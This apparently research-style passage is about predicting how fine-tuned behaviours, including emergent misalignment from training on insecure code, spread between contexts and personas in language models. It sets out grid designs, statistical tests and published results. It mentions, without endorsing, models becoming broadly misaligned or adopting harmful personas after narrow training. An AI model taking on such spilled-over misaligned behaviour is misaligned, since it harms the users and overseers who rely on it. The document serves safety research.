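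The rest of the training data also affects how behavior spreads, much as swapping Poland for Norway changed which country people judged most similar to Austria. This may be why misalignment became mostly limited to prompts with a coding format when Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the insecure code. The format distinguishes the two kinds of answer only when the data contains both.

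A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is a score for misaligned answers, and its gradient is (1, 1) for a coding request and (0, 1) for an ordinary question. The first weight affects only the coding score, while the second affects both scores. The smallest weight change that raises the coding score by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which also raises the ordinary score by 0.5. If the training data also includes an ordinary conversation whose score must stay the same, the smallest change that still raises the coding score by 1 is (1, 0). An ordinary question in a partly code-like format, with gradient (0.5, 1), rises by 0.75 without the ordinary conversation in the training data and by 0.5 with it.

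The cosine between the gradients for coding and ordinary questions is 0.71 in both cases, but spillover from one to the other falls from 0.5 to zero because of a training example that neither shows the behavior nor comes from the source context. Predicting spillover therefore requires the gradients of the whole training set, including the examples that show the model behaving normally.

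## Testing the accounts on the same grid

Zhao and colleagues tested how well distance from the default persona ranks sources, while Kwon and colleagues tested how well hidden-state cosine ranks targets for a single source. The two studies also used different models and behaviors, so their correlations can't show which predictor is better.

A fair comparison would score every account on the same grid. Suppose a researcher picks 20 contexts, including ordinary jobs, odd characters and the default persona, trains the same behavior in each, and tests every model in all 20. With four behaviors and three random seeds, that takes 240 fine-tuning runs, twice as many as Zhao and colleagues ran. Every predictor has to be computed from the model before fine-tuning, so that a developer could use it to choose a training context.

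Most of the accounts have settings, such as a layer, the weights α and β, or the category used for coverage. The researcher could choose these settings using ten of the contexts and score the forecasts on the other ten. Holding out individual cells would make the test too easy, because the rest of a cell's row and column provide a lot of information about it. Splitting the contexts leaves 90 off-diagonal cells in which both source and target are new. Another 200 cells pair an old context with a new one, as when a developer adds a persona to an existing product.

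The amount of training also matters, because the rate of the behavior in other contexts depends on how well the model learned it in the training context. Saving each model at several points during training would let the researcher compare sources both after equal training and at equal rates in the training context.

Any account should also predict better than a baseline that ignores the source and forecasts each target's average rate. Otherwise, it gives no evidence that the relationship between source and target matters. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied persona prompts without fine-tuning and found that apparent transfer can come from calibration to the target.

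### Forecasts for one pair

The table below shows what each account predicts for the default persona and a pirate mentor. As before, the default has three features, and the pirate has those three plus two more. The other assumptions are invented.

| Account | Default to pirate | Pirate to default | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.77 | 0.77 | Each feature is a 0 or a 1 |
| Contrast model | 1.4 | 2.6 | α = 0.8, β = 0.2 |
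| Bayesian account | 1 | 0.6 | Equal weight for each feature |
| Sloman's feature model | 0.6 | 1 | Equal weight for each feature |
| Similarity and coverage | 0.74 | 0.64 | Similarity 0.77; coverage 0.70 for the default, 0.50 for the pirate |
| Distance from the default | 60% | 16% | Pirate at distance 0.022 |
| Gradient overlap, equal learning | 1 | 0.5 | Gradients (1, 1) for the default, (2, 0) for the pirate |
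| Gradient overlap, equal steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | Same gradients |

Each row uses a different scale, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. In several rows, their order would reverse if the default had more features than the pirate or a longer gradient, so the researcher has to write down the features, weights and gradients before training anything.

Separating accounts that agree on the direction also requires more than one pair of contexts. After training on the pirate, for example, distance from the default predicts the same rate of spillover to every target, whereas the Bayesian account predicts more spillover to a ship's captain than to a legal adviser.

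### A grid of values

The closest experiment to this comparison is by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unnecessary padding, from the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained a separate model toward each of 49 values and tested each model on all 66. They did this for four base models, once with preference pairs (DPO) and once with example answers, which produced eight grids.

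The tests used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Before training, Liu and colleagues represented each value in five ways, including an embedding of its description, a persona vector and an average gradient. They compared the cosine similarities between these representations with the grid. Similarities between description embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the results, while the best methods based on the model's activations reached 0.45. Embedding answers that followed or opposed a value predicted the results much better than embedding its description, even with the same encoder, but not as well as the best activation-based methods.

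The layer for persona vectors was chosen because it steered the smaller models best on held-out questions, so it wasn't tuned on the grid. The choice mattered little, since nearly all layers gave similar cosines.

This is good evidence against relying on short descriptions, but it isn't quite a test of how behavior spreads between contexts, because training on honest feedback and testing for brevity changes the behavior as well as the context. Liu and colleagues also used cosine similarity for all five representations, which made every forecast symmetric, so their comparison can't show that a directed account predicts better than a symmetric one.

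### Relabeling the contexts

A grid with 20 contexts has 380 off-diagonal cells, but with one seed they come from only 20 training runs. A run that learns the behavior badly lowers all 19 cells in its row, and a target prompt that already encourages the behavior raises all 19 in its column. In the grids of values, the columns are also linked, because each scenario sets two values against each other. An ordinary significance test treats the cells as independent, so it overstates the evidence.

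The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling whole contexts. The researcher keeps the measured grid fixed and reassigns the context names in the table of predictions, moving each context's row and column together. After each shuffle, the researcher recalculates the correlation, then counts how often it is at least as high as the original. Nathan Mantel published the method in 1967 for detecting clusters of disease. Researchers who study social networks call it QAP, for quadratic assignment procedure.

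In the invented three-context grid, the cosines between contexts have a correlation of 0.78 with the six off-diagonal rates, and a one-sided test that treats the cells as independent gives p = 0.03. But three contexts can be relabeled in only six ways, and two of those do as well as the real labels, so p is actually 0.33. Four contexts have 24 relabelings, which is just enough for a p-value below 0.05, and eight have 40,320.

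Zhao and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by using one narrowness score per source and shuffling those scores. Liu and colleagues used a Mantel test to compare the persona vectors of two models, but not to test their predictors against the grids.

A predictor can pass the Mantel test just because some contexts are strong sources and it happens to give them high scores. To compare two accounts, we therefore need to know which part of the grid each one predicts.

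### Source, target and pair effects

Psychologists use the social relations model to analyze groups whose members all rate one another. Some people give high ratings, some receive them, and some pairs get on unusually well. Applied to spillover, the model is

B(j; i) = m + a(i) + b(j) + g(i, j) + error,

where m is the average of the off-diagonal cells, a(i) is the source effect of context i, b(j) is the target effect of context j, and g(i, j) is what remains for that ordered pair. Only repeated training runs can separate g from the error.

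The row and column averages need a correction, because a context never appears as a target in its own row. With R for a context's row average, C for its column average and n contexts,

a = [ (n − 1)² R + (n − 1) C ] / [ n(n − 2) ] − m (n − 1)/(n − 2).

Swapping R and C gives b. In the invented grid m is 33.3. The nerdy mentor has R = 20 and C = 35, so its source effect is (80 + 70)/3 − 66.7 = −16.7 points. The full results are:

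| Context | Source effect | Target effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy mentor | −16.7 | −6.7 |
| Helpful assistant | +30.0 | +16.7 |
| Legal adviser | −13.3 | −10.0 |

The helpful assistant is both the strongest source and the strongest target. These effects predict a rate of 33.3 + 30.0 − 6.7 = 56.7% from the assistant to the mentor, and the actual rate is 60%. The predictions for all six cells are off by 3.3 points, too low in three and too high in the other three. These errors produce the −20 in the triangle test. Three contexts are too few to estimate pair effects properly, so a real analysis needs at least four.

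A pair effect has a symmetric part, the average of g(i, j) and g(j, i), and a directional part, half their difference. The researcher can therefore test each account against the specific effects it should predict. Distance from the default should predict the source effects, and gradient length should predict both source and target effects. Cosine similarity should predict the symmetric part of the pair effects, although it may also give high scores to contexts that are close to all the others. The Bayesian account, Sloman's model and gradient overlap at equal learning multiply or divide their terms, so the researcher should take logarithms of the rates before testing them. Otherwise the division alone can create a directional part. When each account is tested on the scale where its effects are additive, only coverage with nested categories and gradient overlap with several examples per context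 can produce a directional part.

The 0.45 from Liu and colleagues combines all these parts. Half of their grids start from base models with no assistant training, and almost any helpful example answers might push such a model toward many of the values at once. That would be a target effect, and there is no particular reason to expect the cosine between two values to capture it. Cosine may do considerably better, or worse, on the pair effects alone.

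### How much is predictable

A predictor computed in advance cannot forecast the random differences between training runs, which limits how well it can correlate with the measured results. If two grids trained with different seeds have a correlation of r, a perfect forecast of the average result would have a correlation of about √r with either one. With r = 0.64, the limit is 0.80, so a predictor that reaches 0.72 is at 90% of the limit. Averaging three seeds raises r to 3 × 0.64/(1 + 2 × 0.64) = 0.84 and the limit to 0.92.

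The limit could be low for behaviors that vary a lot between seeds, as the Hitler persona did in the inoculation experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

Noise doesn't seem to have limited the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' predictors much. Their grids for different base models had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 when the training method was the same. Noise would have lowered those correlations, so a perfect forecast could probably score above 0.9. A grid from another model, when available, is also a far better predictor than any cosine similarity they tried. Correlations between the two training methods were only 0.58 to 0.69, so a forecast also has to account for the training method.

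Symmetric predictors have a further limit. Liu and colleagues estimated it by correlating each grid with a symmetrized copy of itself, which gave 0.86 to 0.92. This sounds as if there were little asymmetry left to explain, but the figure has a high floor. If t is the correlation between the grid and its transpose, the limit is roughly

√( (1 + t)/2 ),

which is 0.71 even when t is zero and the grid is pure noise. A limit of 0.89 corresponds to t = 0.58. For the transfer map of Siboni and Rostami, where t was 0.30, the same formula gives 0.81. Transfer between values therefore looks more symmetric than transfer between tasks, but not nearly perfectly symmetric.

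### Ceilings and false asymmetry

Because a rate can't exceed 100%, symmetric spillover between two contexts can look asymmetric in percentage points. Suppose training in either context raises the behavior's rate in the other by one probit unit, and that before training the rate is 50% in the first context and 97.7% in the second. Spillover then raises the first rate to 84%, a gain of 34 points, but the second only to 99.9%, a gain of about 2 points. Changes also look small near zero, where one probit unit takes a rate from 0.1% to 2.3%.

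The probit scale is only a partial fix. A rate of exactly 100% would be infinite on it, so Mukherjee and colleagues add 0.5 to the count of misbehaviors and 1 to the total number of answers. Near the ceiling, the score can then depend more on the number of answers sampled than on the model. A model that misbehaves in 100 of 100 answers scores 2.58, while one that misbehaves in 400 of 400 scores 3.02.

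Liu and colleagues used another correction, the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closes. A rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 50% to 75% both count as 0.5. On the probit scale these are 0.36 and 0.67 units, so whether the two effects are equal depends on the correction. For falls, Liu and colleagues divided by the starting score instead. Otherwise, a fall from 90% to 30% would count as −6, and a few such cells could dominate the grid.

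Four scoring methods ranked the cells almost identically in the one grid where they were compared, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Differences between directions are probably more sensitive to the scoring method, because calculating them means subtracting cells in two columns that may have different ceilings.

The simplest protection is to choose behaviors and training lengths that keep most rates well away from 0% and 100%. Siboni and Rostami left term matching out of some comparisons because models scored near the ceiling on it. Comparing targets with the same rate before training also helps, because the same direction is then stronger on every increasing scale.

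### How the published studies measure up

No published study meets all the demands of the contest.

| Study | Contexts | Predictor measured before or after training | Layer chosen on held-out data | Both directions measured | Rival predictors compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 49 source values, 66 target values | Before | Yes, by steering | Yes, among the 49 | Five, all scored by cosine |
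| Zhao and colleagues | 15 source prompts | Before | No, a fixed middle band | Yes, but analyzed only as row averages | No |
| Siboni and Rostami | 8 kinds of task | Before the test runs, but from earlier fine-tuning | No layer needed | Yes | Yes, including text embeddings |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 6 subjects for unsafe advice, 5 for sycophancy; 2 sources each | After | No layer needed | For one pair per behavior | No |
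| Kwon and colleagues | 1 source prompt per behavior, 18 or 20 targets | After | Unclear | No | Yes, text measures |

Zhao and colleagues' grids are the most relevant to spillover between contexts. Each grid covers 15 prompts and has 210 off-diagonal cells, enough to estimate source and target effects separately. Zhao and colleagues have promised to release their code, but the full grids would be more useful than the code alone.

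Liu and colleagues have released their code and data. In each of the eight grids, the 49 values that serve as both source and target form 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triangles, enough to estimate source, target and pair effects and to test directed measures against cosine. This reanalysis needs no new fine-tuning. It would cover only values, so a directed measure that outperformed cosine would still need to be tested on prompts.

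Siboni and Rostami have published the evidence behind their tables, including the recorded forecasts. Eight tasks is a small sample for comparing accounts with several adjustable settings, but the data could show whether gradient overlap predicts the directional differences between pairs of tasks that remain after accounting for source and target effects. Mukherjee and colleagues also have a public repository. It has only two source subjects per behavior, so it is better suited to questions about training strength than to questions about direction.

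### Asking a model for the forecast

A language model can also forecast spillover directly, with no explicit measure of similarity, which makes it a natural baseline for the contest.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) asked three models whether fine-tuning them on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. Some prompts asked directly, some first had the model reflect on a theory of how fine-tuning selects personas, and some replaced the name of the trained trait with five training examples. Qwen3.5-9B's answers only weakly predicted the actual effects of fine-tuning it.

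Anthropic's Claude did somewhat better as an outside forecaster, with correlations of about 0.21 to 0.35. Giving it a theory of generalization didn't clearly help. Two references did better, one based on the effects of a system prompt and the other on the results of fine-tuning other models, but they cover only some of the cells used for Claude. The system-prompt reference is especially useful because it takes little compute, so a predictor that requires access to hidden states should at least beat it.

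A forecast can also get the direction of a change right but its size badly wrong. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports a method that predicted a 23.2% rate of an unintended preference in Qwen2.5-32B, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. Baselines using keywords and meaning predicted 0%. In tests on two other models, the method took 10% to 27% as much GPU time as fine-tuning.

Researchers have also trained models to make these forecasts. They fine-tuned copies of a model on 100 kinds of slightly harmful advice, used the results for 50 of them to train a forecaster, and tested it on pairs that included at least one of the other 50. A forecaster built from a model with 4 billion parameters had smaller errors than both an untrained model shown the same examples and averages for the source or the target.

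The forecaster with half a billion parameters predicted less accurately than the target averages. Those averages were almost perfect predictors, so the choice of training advice had hardly affected the results and there was little spillover to predict. The larger forecaster's success is more encouraging, but a person could also guess that bad career advice leads to bad financial advice. The researchers tried to add cases that people wouldn't guess, but couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.
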